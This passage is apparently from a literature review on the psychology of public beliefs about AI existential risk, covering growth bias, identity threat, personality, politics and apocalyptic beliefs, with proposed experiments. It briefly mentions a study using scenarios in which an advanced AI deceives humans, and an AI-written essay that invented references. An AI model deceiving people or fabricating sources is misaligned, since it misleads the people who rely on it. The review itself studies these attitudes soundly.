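People also agreed slightly more when growth was slow, which Meikle had predicted from exponential growth bias. But the forecast date was about 4516 for the slow-growth group and about 2055 for the fast-growth group, and almost any development is more likely within 2,500 years than within 40. The fast-growth date was also wrong, because at 50% a year, 50,000 jobs in 2018 would grow to all 125 million by about 2038.

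Meikle expected growth bias to be worse for bad outcomes but found no such interaction. This is very weak evidence against one, because each of the six groups had only about 150 people. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, it had to be about 0.46 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole difference between desirable and aversive outcomes.

| Experiment | Agreement with the unwelcome forecast | Agreement with the comparison | Difference (*d*) | What else differed |
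|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or chimpanzees; 802 people | 4.29 | 4.54 | 0.16 | Starting point, and so the size of the claim |
| Good and bad endings; 639 people | 3.66 | 4.16 (neutral); 4.15 (good) | 0.39; 0.38 | How plausible the ending was |
| A future without jobs; 909 people | 3.48 | 4.09 | 0.34 | Replacing workers or helping them |

In the last two experiments, which version of the forecast people were given accounted for about 3% of the variation in their answers. Even if wishful thinking explained all of that 3%, nearly all the variation would have other causes.

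### The published article

Six years after the dissertation, Meikle and Bonner published a six-page version of the argument, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in the journal Technology, Mind, and Behavior. It contains two experiments with several hundred participants, according to an April 2024 press release from the University of Kansas, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. As in the chimpanzee experiment, people sometimes rejected the unwelcome results of growth rates they had predicted themselves. The press release also quotes a question that isn't in the dissertation, about how positive people feel when they imagine AI equalling human intelligence in 20 years. At least some of the published work therefore seems to be new or redesigned, so the dissertation's figures shouldn't be attributed to the article.

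The press release connects the findings to existential risk and quotes Meikle as saying that people may be "sticking our head in the sand", but the experiments it describes concern AI's intelligence and its consequences more generally. The release also gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much, and the error shows how easy it is to get exponential growth wrong.

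### Comforting beliefs and resignation

Meikle also points to a 2018 Gallup poll in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Most of them could be right, even though this looks like wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in five, four in five workers would be right that their own jobs were safe.

*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) raises a similar question about everyday life. Its American participants thought people they knew well were much less likely than the general population to use chatbots to write messages. The study suggests that people prefer to think well of those close to them. But participants also knew more about their friends' habits than about strangers', so some may have been right.

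*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) treats comforting beliefs about AI as a trait, AI pessimism aversion, which it defines as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. In an international sample of 543 people, those who felt in control of their own lives tended to have more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of that link. But pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may be little more than another measure of liking AI. The data are also correlational, so they can't establish whether people play down the dangers because they like AI or like AI because they have concluded that the dangers are small.

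Another problem with the definition is that a view is "overly" optimistic only if the dangers are greater than the person thinks. Someone who has studied the arguments and found them weak could get the same score as someone who refuses to think about them. The researchers were surprised that pessimism aversion was almost unrelated to a general dislike of risk.

In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) looked for denial by interviewing 13 people who worked in areas such as finance, technology and public administration. Each person read one of three invented stories, in which an AI system blacked out several countries, froze poor customers' bank accounts or leaked the private data of millions. They then read a related newspaper headline. They answered the same questions about AI before the story, after it and after the headline.

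The researchers mostly found what they call reluctant acceptance, not the denial they had expected. Participants knew about risks to jobs and privacy but felt unable to do anything about them, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?" Their ratings also suggest that they were not refusing to see the risks. On a ten-point scale, average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33 after the story, while agreement that AI companies need stricter regulation rose from 8.25 to 9.42.

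These figures are only suggestive. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that there was no comparison group, that every story was negative, and that participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. One person's answers also seem to be missing, because several medians end in a half, which can't happen with 13 whole-number answers. The questionnaire included the statement that AI poses no real threat to humanity, but the published results don't cover it.

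The interviews also show how easily researchers can mistake an opinion for a bias. Meier and colleagues cite a participant who expected AI mainly to benefit their work, and saw no significant risk in it, as an example of optimism bias. The participant may have been describing their job accurately. The finding of resignation is more useful for research on existential risk, because a resigned person might give a high probability of catastrophe and still report little worry.

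### Separating the wish from the claim

A cleaner experiment would change how welcome a forecast is without changing the forecast. Participants would first read about a government plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI. One group would read that the plan replaces workers' full income, and the other that it pays very little. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2040. Because both groups would read about a plan, neither would have more reason to think that officials expect powerful AI. The researchers would also ask participants how much they would like the forecast to come true, to check that the generous plan made it more welcome.

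The same experiment could test for exponential growth bias by showing half of each group only a yearly growth rate and the other half the results worked out year by year. The worked-out figures should raise people's estimates if they underestimate AI because they misjudge growth, while the generous plan should raise them if people are resisting an unwelcome future.

Some people might be unmoved by either change. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether artificial general intelligence will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. A person who believes that new technology always spreads slowly would doubt both good and bad AI futures, and arithmetic wouldn't change their mind. Asking the same people about fusion power or gene therapy would show whether their doubts were specific to AI.

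Researchers would need about 390 people per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two plans. They would need about 3,100 people in total to test whether the plan's effect depended on how the growth figures were presented, if the two effects also differed by 0.2 standard deviations.

Another approach is to test whether people misread evidence in the direction they prefer. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (2025) describes two online experiments in Germany on whether people's attitudes to AI, and to regulating it, affect how they interpret information about the performance of AI systems in public administration. If the information has one correct reading, researchers can count mistakes in both directions, so the method could detect bias in enthusiasts as well as doubters.

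Researchers can't make extinction appealing, but they can vary what people believe they would have to give up to prevent it. One group might read that preventing extinction would mean giving up new medical treatments for a decade, and another that it would require almost no sacrifices. Both would then estimate the chance of extinction if nobody acted. That chance doesn't depend on what prevention would require, so a lower estimate from the first group would be good evidence of wishful thinking.

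## Does AI threaten people's pride in human or personal intelligence, and how do they respond?

Pride might be one reason people don't want AI to become powerful. Experiments suggest that news of AI's abilities makes people less sure of what sets humans apart. Some people then value feelings and relationships more, some think less of AI's work, and some see AI as more harmful. None of these experiments included questions about extinction, so they can't show whether hurt pride makes people more or less worried about it.

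### What AI could threaten

People can be proud of human intelligence, of their profession's expertise or of their own cleverness, and AI could threaten one of these without threatening the others. A retired gardener with no job or reputation to lose may still hate the idea of thinking machines. The cleverest student in a class may resent a chatbot that writes better essays, but have no opinion about humanity's place in the universe.

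The usual explanation of the threat to human distinctiveness comes from social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their self-respect from their groups and define those groups by contrast with others. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the psychologist Benoît Monin, who points out that when people compared themselves with animals, they saw language, reason and logic as what made humans special. Those traits don't distinguish people from computers that use language and logic. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort distinctiveness threat.

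*Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* applies identity threat theory to professions. The theory defines a threat as "potential harm to the value, meanings, or enactment of an identity". For a doctor, the value is the respect that comes with the job, the meanings are what the doctor thinks the job stands for, and the enactment is the work itself, such as making a diagnosis. AI could take over diagnosis without reducing patients' respect for doctors.

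*Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* addresses personal intellectual identity more directly. Its definition of threat includes harm to the value of students' own abilities and to their social status. The paper distinguishes this threat from a generally negative attitude to AI. For example, a student might consider AI unfair and unreliable without feeling less clever because of it.

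Researchers also distinguish realistic threats to safety, jobs and material resources from symbolic threats to values, beliefs and identity (Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues, 2026, *When the Source Is Artificial*). Extinction is the most extreme realistic threat, and the idea that machines write better poetry than people is a symbolic one.

Questionnaires don't separate the two very well. Among the 138 people in Gabbiadini and colleagues' study, scores for realistic threat and identity threat correlated at 0.80. The two scales had reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.87, so without errors of measurement the correlation would be about

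0.80 / √(0.82 × 0.87) ≈ 0.95.

People who thought AI threatened human uniqueness nearly always thought it threatened jobs too. So if a survey found that identity threat went along with worry about extinction, researchers would still have to rule out fear for jobs, or simple dislike of AI, as the reason.

People whose pride is hurt may fear AI or belittle it, so identity threat predicts both alarm and dismissal. They may also decide that intelligence was never the most important thing about being human.

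### Changing what counts as human

Monin and Erik Santoro, then a doctoral student at Stanford, became interested in the subject when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. According to Simmons, they noticed that people discussing the news seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI couldn't do yet. People also said that AI was only mimicry and pattern matching. That could be a way of protecting their pride, but someone with no pride at stake might say the same after studying how the program works.

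In experiments published in 2023, Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as logic, language and memory, while the other ten are distinctive to humans, such as humour, beliefs and love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive ones. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

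Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect". They found it again in further experiments, even when participants learned only that AI was improving. Nearly 5,000 people took part in total. An experiment with about 400 people in each group can usually detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the effect could be reliable without being large.

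To the researchers' surprise, people did not rate the shared attributes as any less essential. They still thought that logic was part of being human, even though computers are good at it.

Hurt pride is only one possible explanation. Reading about machines may instead remind people of what machines lack, which could happen without their feeling threatened.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports a different pattern in three experiments on "agency", the capacity to think and act, with 920 people in China. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. All 240 then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was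 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.20 among those who read about limited ones and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

The second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar difference of about 0.48 standard deviations between the high-agency and low-agency groups. Ratings of the capacity for experience, such as having desires and emotions, did not differ. The Chinese participants therefore gave lower ratings only to what robots could do, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants gave higher ratings only to the attributes that humans did not share with AI.

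The researchers suggest that the attributes explain part of the conflict. Santoro and Monin's shared list included attributes that people have long associated with machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds, so their ratings may already have been too low to fall much further. The wording of the question could be just as important. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human, while the Chinese participants had to say whether it was more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may conclude that planning matters a great deal for robots. They will then answer closer to the robot end of the scale, even if they think planning matters just as much to humans as before.

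The Chinese experiments tried to measure the threat itself. People who read about capable robots scored 5.10 out of 7 for distinctiveness threat, compared with 4.09 for those who read about limited ones. This difference in threat statistically accounted for part of the change in their ratings of agency. In the third experiment, 330 people read either that robots' behaviour showed human-like agency or that it didn't. Those who read that it did rated agency as less central to humanity, but only by about 0.24 standard deviations.

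However, one of the three statements in the threat measure was that "the differences between machines and humans have become increasingly flimsy". Someone who welcomes this change could also agree with it. The measure may therefore show that people believed the gap was closing, whether or not it bothered them.

It is unclear how redefining humanity would affect views of existential risk. People who decide that love and humour are what matter about being human might more easily accept that a machine could reason better than any human, and so take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously. They might also find such a machine less frightening, although an AI could be dangerous without being capable of love or humour.

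### Playing down what AI can do

The best evidence that people look down on AI concerns creative work. Reich and Teeny report experiments from 2024 and 2025 with 6,801 people in total in the US and UK in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* Participants saw a piece of work and were told that either an AI system or another survey participant had created it. The work was the same in both cases. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have done better.

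| Work | Confidence if "AI" made it | Confidence if a "person" made it | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Short story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | 0.01 |

The poem was actually by Robert Frost, one of America's best-known poets, and people felt more able to outdo it when they thought AI had written it. Of those who believed AI had written the story, 23.5% were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. In the caption experiment, everyone wrote a caption. Those who had seen an "AI" caption thought theirs was funnier, but three judges who didn't know which group the writers were in saw no difference.

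This looks like a way for participants to protect their intellectual identity, but they may just have had a low opinion of AI's creative abilities. Reich and Teeny found that this opinion could change. In two further experiments with 800 people each, participants were less confident after reading that the AI had emotional depth or was authentic. Descriptions of human creators had the same effect. People determined to deny that machines could be creative would presumably have ignored the descriptions of the AI.

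Reich and Teeny also compared seeing AI's work only with seeing another person's work. Without a group that saw no work, we can't tell whether AI's work made people more confident or a person's work made them less confident. Participants thought AI and people were about equally capable of writing the factual paragraph, which may be why the label made no difference there. Reich and Teeny did not test what happens when people regard AI as clearly superior, which is the case that matters most for intellectual identity.

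Other research has also found that people mark down creative work when they think it comes from a machine. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which this bias was very hard to overcome. It is less certain that people also mark down AI's reasoning, which is more relevant to forecasts of powerful AI.

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two short essays on the same subject, one by an AI system and one by a student. About nine in ten could tell which was the AI's. Students made errors in favour of whichever essay they preferred. Those who preferred the AI essay tended to praise its evidence, although the AI had invented its references. Those who preferred the human essay tended to overlook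 the AI essay's clear structure and to mistake the student's fluent style for good logic.

In a second study, with 233 students, Cun and colleagues also measured opinions of AI writing. They conclude that people's existing beliefs about AI's logic affect how they rate its arguments. But in the averages they report, students who rated the AI essay higher had a less favourable view of AI's logic (3.46 out of 6) than students who rated the essay lower (3.76). Either the averages are mislabelled or the conclusion is backwards.

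Even a clear link wouldn't show that the belief came first. In the first study, students described their view of AI writing after reading and rating the essays, so a bad AI essay could have lowered their opinion of AI. To test whether belief comes first, an experiment would have to change people's beliefs about machine thinking before they read anything.

### Seeing AI as a danger

Gabbiadini and colleagues tested whether AI's involvement alone makes people feel threatened. They showed participants, mostly young Italian women, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop and told them that either an AI system or a professional video maker had produced it. Some participants watched a flawless video, which was the same for both supposed makers. Others watched a faulty one, in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim (if attributed to AI) or the picture was shaky and blurred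 (if attributed to the video maker).

People who thought AI had made a video reported more negative emotions than those who didn't (an average of 2.65 out of 7, compared with 1.88) and scored higher on identity threat (4.20, compared with 3.53). Whether the video was faulty made no reliable difference, so seeing mistakes apparently didn't reassure people that humans were still ahead of AI.

The AI label had no reliable effect on realistic threat, which includes job losses. This fits the idea that people can feel their identity is threatened without becoming more afraid of material harm. But the estimated effect on realistic threat was about 0.2 standard deviations, and a study with 138 people would miss an effect of that size about four times in five. The researchers also excluded 37 people who failed a question about who had made the video. If more people failed it in one group than in the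 other, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking about existential risk. In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an invented AI assistant. In one version, Corion was autonomous. When a breeze cooled the room, Corion turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. In another, Corion was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful they thought AI in general was, including whether it might harm future generations.

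Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was smaller in larger samples, at 0.28 standard deviations among 254 people, about 0.24 among 741 and about 0.11 among 1,451. Autonomy did not make people more likely to support bans on advanced AI, although people who saw more harm in AI tended to support them.

Describing an AI as sentient made AI seem more harmful in one experiment with 256 people, but not in the two larger ones. This fits poorly with the idea that people fear AI because it takes away what makes humans special. Feelings and desires are among the attributes that Santoro and Monin's readers emphasized as human, so a machine that has them should seem the most threatening. But describing Corion as sentient mostly made people think that AI deserved better treatment. Participants seem to have worried more about what an AI might do than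 about how much it resembled them.

Pauketat and colleagues didn't measure identity threat separately, and they point out that their questions about harm mix realistic and symbolic threats. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who read that robots were autonomous saw them as a greater threat to both human uniqueness and human safety. Autonomy may therefore both hurt people's pride and frighten them, without the hurt pride causing the fear.

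People can also fear AI because it seems too unlike a human. In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each country. Participants rated how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist needed each of eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence. They also rated how much of each trait AI could ever have, and how afraid they would be of AI doing each job. Fear tended to be greater where people thought AI fell short of what the job required.

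People who play down AI's abilities may still be afraid of it. Someone may think that a machine could never understand justice, and fear machine judges for that reason. A low opinion of AI could make people doubt that it will ever overpower humanity, but also make them more afraid of giving it any power.

### Experts and their professions

Doctors, programmers, academics and writers have spent years acquiring skills that AI may match, so they are obvious people to ask about intellectual identity. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* asked psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service whether they intended to use generative AI and whether AI threatened their professional identity. Those who felt more threatened were less inclined to use it, even after accounting for how useful and easy to use they thought it was.

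Adding identity threat to the other measures raised the explained share of variation in people's intentions only from 78.3% to 78.7%. A single measure whose correlation with intentions was about 0.06 would explain the same 0.4 percentage points on its own. Identity threat could still have mattered more than this increase suggests if it also made people consider AI less useful, because the analysis would then have counted part of its effect as an effect of usefulness.

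People's intention to use AI is also a poor measure of their views on existential risk. Heavy users can still be alarmed by what AI may become, and a psychologist who refuses to use it may think it is too stupid to be dangerous. Researchers could easily add a question about extinction to such surveys to find out whether professionals who feel threatened by AI lean towards either view.

### When would hurt pride lead to alarm, and when to dismissal?

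The table shows what each experiment or survey could reveal about the different responses.

| Study | What participants judged | Did it measure existential risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Monin | How essential 20 attributes are to being human | No |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Whether agency is more essential for humans or robots | No |
| Reich and Teeny | Their own ability compared with an AI's or a person's | No |
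| Cun and colleagues | The logic of an AI essay and a human one | No |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues | Emotions, and threats to jobs and identity | No |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Harm from AI, and support for bans | Not directly; one item on harm to future generations |
| Dong and colleagues | Fear of AI in six occupations | No |

Almost any result could seem to support an identity theory. Critics can attribute a famous scientist's opinion to threatened status whether the scientist says that AI will never match human thought or that it may soon destroy humanity. The theory explains neither opinion unless it specifies when each response occurs.

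People may dismiss AI while its failings are easy to point to, then turn to fear or to redefining humanity when they are not. Reich and Teeny's results fit the first part of this pattern, since people felt superior to AI at creative tasks, where they thought it was weak. If this is right, the same people should also move from dismissal to alarm as AI improves, which researchers could check by surveying them repeatedly.

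How people respond may also depend on what else they have to be proud of. Someone who values their kindness as much as their cleverness can shift their pride towards kindness. A mathematician with few other interests would find that harder, and might have a stronger motive to deny that a machine can really do mathematics.

People who identify with AI may not feel threatened by it. An engineer can take pride in what AI achieves, as parents do in their children. The evidence is mixed. *Beyond Overlap* describes earlier research in which people who identified with AI saw less threat to their occupation, and a more recent study that found no direct effect.

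*AI-induced dehumanization* is a good model for such a rule, although it concerns how people see one another. It found that AI with social and emotional abilities led people to see actual humans as less human, and that the effect reversed when the AI had abilities no human could have. The theory predicts which kind of AI should produce which response, so an experiment can prove it wrong.

Pride in their intelligence could also shape people's opinions about AI risk even if they don't feel outdone by AI. One person may enjoy being among the few who have understood a difficult argument for catastrophe, while another may enjoy being too shrewd to fall for hype. Both would be defending a flattering picture of themselves.

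### An experiment on intellectual identity

To find out, researchers would have to ask about AI's future abilities separately from the danger. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work this century, and a 10% chance that humanity would then die out because of it. If only AI that capable could cause extinction, the total risk is

0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

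Hurt pride might make this person doubt that machines can match people, lowering the 80% to 50%. It might also make any machine that did so seem more sinister, raising the 10% to 16%. The total would still be 8% (0.5 × 0.16), so researchers who asked only for the total would wrongly conclude that pride had no effect.

Opposite responses in different people could cancel out too. If half of those who felt threatened raised their estimate by 10 percentage points and half lowered it by 10, the average wouldn't change. But the answers would be more spread out. If they had a standard deviation of 20 points to begin with, it would rise to about

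√(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4.

If the answers followed a bell curve, researchers would need about 630 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. They would need more in practice, because most estimates of extinction risk tend to be near zero and a few are very high.

The experiment would begin with a questionnaire on intellectual identity, with statements such as "Being intelligent is an important part of who I am". Participants would complete it a week or two before the rest of the experiment, so that it didn't make them wary. The researchers would also measure reasoning ability, since people who are proud of their intelligence may simply be more intelligent. Doctors, programmers, academics and writers could take part alongside the general public.

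At the main session, everyone would attempt ten hard reasoning problems, then learn how an AI system and the average person did on them. Participants would be randomly split into three equal groups. The first group would also see their own scores next to the AI's, which should threaten their intellectual identity, and would write about something neutral, such as their route to work. The second group would not see their scores and would spend five minutes writing about a friendship or a value that matters to them. This is a common way of affirming people's sense of worth, and should leave them with less need to defend their intelligence. The third group would not see their scores and would write about the same neutral topic as the first.

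Giving all participants the same facts about AI is essential. If only the threatened group read that AI had beaten the experts, they might raise their forecasts because of what they learned rather than because of hurt pride. Meikle's comparison of humans with chimpanzees had a related problem because the two groups of participants judged different claims.

All participants would then estimate the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2050, and the chance of human extinction by 2100 both if it does and if it doesn't. They would separately report how worried they are, and rate how essential logic, humour and love are to being human. They would also estimate the chance of a deadly pandemic, to show whether a disappointing score had simply made them more pessimistic in general.

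People who respond by dismissing AI would give lower forecasts of its abilities, while people who respond with alarm would give higher estimates of the chance of extinction if AI does become that capable. People who redefine humanity instead would rate humour or love more highly, but their forecasts would stay the same. To test the rule about AI's failings, half of each group could watch the AI solve the problems step by step, while the other half saw only its score. Those who watched should find the AI harder to dismiss.

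The effects should be strongest in people who care most about being intelligent. The researchers would need about 4,700 people across the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects on the more and less proud halves of the sample. The affirmed group would be especially informative, because affirmation should move people back towards what they would think if their pride were not involved. If affirmation raised their forecasts of AI's abilities, that would indicate that pride had contributed to their dismissal of AI, and a fall in their estimates of the chance of extinction would indicate that it had contributed to their alarm.

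## Do personality, politics and religion predict worry better than thinking style?

Nobody seems to have compared personality, politics and religion with thinking style as predictors of worry about extinction from AI. Anxious people tend to view AI in general more negatively, and spiritual people worry slightly more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. Political views predict little. Beliefs about the end of the world are more closely linked to how seriously people take global dangers, but partly because the questions used to measure the two overlap.

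### How a third trait can create or hide a link

These traits matter even if we only want to study thinking style. If anxious people enjoy thinking less and also worry more about AI, a survey will show that people who enjoy thinking worry less, even if thinking has no effect on worry.

Suppose that anxiety correlates at −0.3 with need for cognition and at 0.4 with worry, and that nothing else connects need for cognition with worry. Those two will then correlate at −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. To hold anxiety constant, researchers calculate a partial correlation, which is roughly the correlation among people who are equally anxious:

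(−0.12 − (−0.3 × 0.4)) / √((1 − 0.3²)(1 − 0.4²)) = 0.

The link has vanished. Anxiety could also hide a real link. If need for cognition and worry were uncorrelated in the same survey, their partial correlation after controlling for anxiety would be about 0.14, meaning that among equally anxious people, those who enjoy thinking would worry a little more.

Controlling for anxiety removes the false link only to the extent that the questionnaire measures anxiety reliably. If its reliability were 0.5, the partial correlation in the first example would be about −0.06, so half of the false link would remain.

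### Anxious, lonely and agreeable people

Personality researchers mostly use the Big Five traits: openness to new experiences and ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Neuroticism has the most consistent link with views of AI.

In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. These ratings measure worry, whereas "P(doom)" usually means a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that more neurotic and lonelier people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Agreeable people and those with more self-esteem and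 social confidence had more favourable views.

That result covers opinions of AI's impact in general, not only fear of a takeover. Lonely and anxious people may also give gloomier answers about almost anything, and a few questions about an unrelated danger would have helped to check this. The personality test had only ten items, two per trait, so it could easily have missed weak links with the other traits.

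*How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of 281 British and 281 Arab participants in which more neurotic people also viewed AI more negatively. Other traits mattered in only one group, with agreeable people more positive in the British sample and extraverted and conscientious people more positive in the Arab one. However, the researchers asked what AI contributed to participants' own well-being, so someone whose work is easier because of AI could give a high score and still fear extinction.

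Distrust may matter as well as anxiety. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who distrusted corporations or tended to believe in conspiracies had more negative attitudes to AI. This could be relevant to worry about existential risk, since companies are building AI and people who distrust them have less reason to expect them to be careful.

Hardly any personality studies have measured how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. In one exception, now several years old, 325 people rated the plausibility and probability of scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an advanced AI deceives humans as a result of its intelligence. The participants also completed tests of the Big Five personality traits and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy.

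The Dark Triad traits were related to how people judged these scenarios, but only among participants who said they knew something about machine learning. A link that appears in only one part of a sample can easily be due to chance, so this result needs to be replicated. It concerns only the chance that an AI would deceive people, which is one step towards extinction. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also helped to predict how risky people found present-day AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five.

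### People who work on AI safety

Early reviewers of the adversarial collaboration suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences, and the researchers wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. There is a little evidence about the personality of the concerned group. About 125 AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who did not work on alignment filled in a Big Five personality questionnaire. They had mostly found it through online forums.

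The effective altruists and the alignment researchers both scored higher than the general population on openness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and extraversion. The openness scores fit the idea that people who worry about AI are unusually open, but the conscientiousness scores don't fit the idea that they are unusually careless. The effective altruists scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than the alignment researchers.

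These results can't explain why AI specialists disagree, because the survey had no group of sceptical specialists. Researchers in any field may well be more open and conscientious than the public. The figures for the general population also came from a separate study, so differences in age or education could have produced some of the gaps. A better study would compare alignment researchers with other AI researchers of the same age.

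AI safety researchers also differ in gender from the people who worry most about AI. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers. But among the 159 Americans whom Coelho and colleagues surveyed, women were more afraid of the singularity than men, and a randomly chosen woman would be more afraid than a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time. So people probably don't go into AI safety research only because they have more of the traits that make members of the public worry.

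### Expecting the end of the world

Some people expect the world to end soon for reasons unrelated to AI. In *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues report that about a third of Americans believe it will happen in their lifetime. The team developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or not religious.

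The questionnaire measures five beliefs: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on divine causes and were more likely to see the end as a step towards something better. Nonreligious people scored very low on both.

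Each participant then read about one kind of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They rated how severe it was and how much of the harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

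*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who thought the end of the world was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who expected humans to cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These links remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism.

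People who expect the world to end soon can therefore differ in whether they want to act. One might want governments to prevent it, while another who is equally sure it's coming thinks that nobody can or should. In a survey about AI, both might report a high chance of catastrophe but disagree completely about policy.

People who thought the end would be good were more tolerant of risk but also more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. The choice of actions may partly explain this, since someone who looks forward to a new world might like the idea of overthrowing the social order whether or not it would prevent a disaster. That choice also makes the measure a poor guide to ordinary support for AI safety, because a person can want strict testing of AI models and be horrified by martial law.

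The technological category covered disinformation as well as AI, as DW reports in *American apocalypse* (2026), so the findings aren't about AI alone. Only about 280 people would have read about that category. Billet also told DW that some people took "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others pictured the collapse or transformation of civilisation.

End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39, which is large for this field. But this figure is for five beliefs combined, and some of them are close to being worries about global risk themselves. Someone who fears that AI will soon kill everyone would naturally agree that the end is near and that humans will cause it, but that belief would be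 a result of their worry about AI.

This objection applies less to the belief in a divine cause, because no opinion about AI implies that belief. Its link with opposing extreme action is therefore better evidence that a person's worldview affects how they respond to a danger.

### Conservatives, liberals and the changing question

Older research found that conservatives were warier of AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 400 Americans about driverless cars and medical diagnosis. People who were one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable relying on AI to drive and 0.13 less comfortable relying on it for diagnosis, with age, gender, income and education held constant. More conservative people also saw both uses as riskier, but the link between conservatism and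 the perceived risk of relying on AI in general was only 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

Castelo and Ward explain the political divide by conservatives' greater sensitivity to threats. They predicted and found a divide only where a mistake by AI would have serious consequences. In the YouGov poll on AI ending humanity, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. If the explanation also applied to extinction, the most serious consequence possible, conservatives should have been more concerned than liberals.

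In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that political alignment did not significantly predict people's average concern. Being a woman and being spiritual were the only noticeable predictors, and both effects were small.

All 12 background traits in the analysis, including education, income, religiosity and self-rated knowledge of AI, together explained 8% of the variation in concern. That figure is probably too high, because 12 traits with no real connection to concern would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size. A more realistic estimate is 5%.

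The lack of a political effect is uncertain because the analysis included three overlapping measures of conservatism (general, fiscal and social), and each can look unimportant even if politics matters. Averaging 16 concerns can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. More conservative people were less concerned about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and about biased AI (−0.16).

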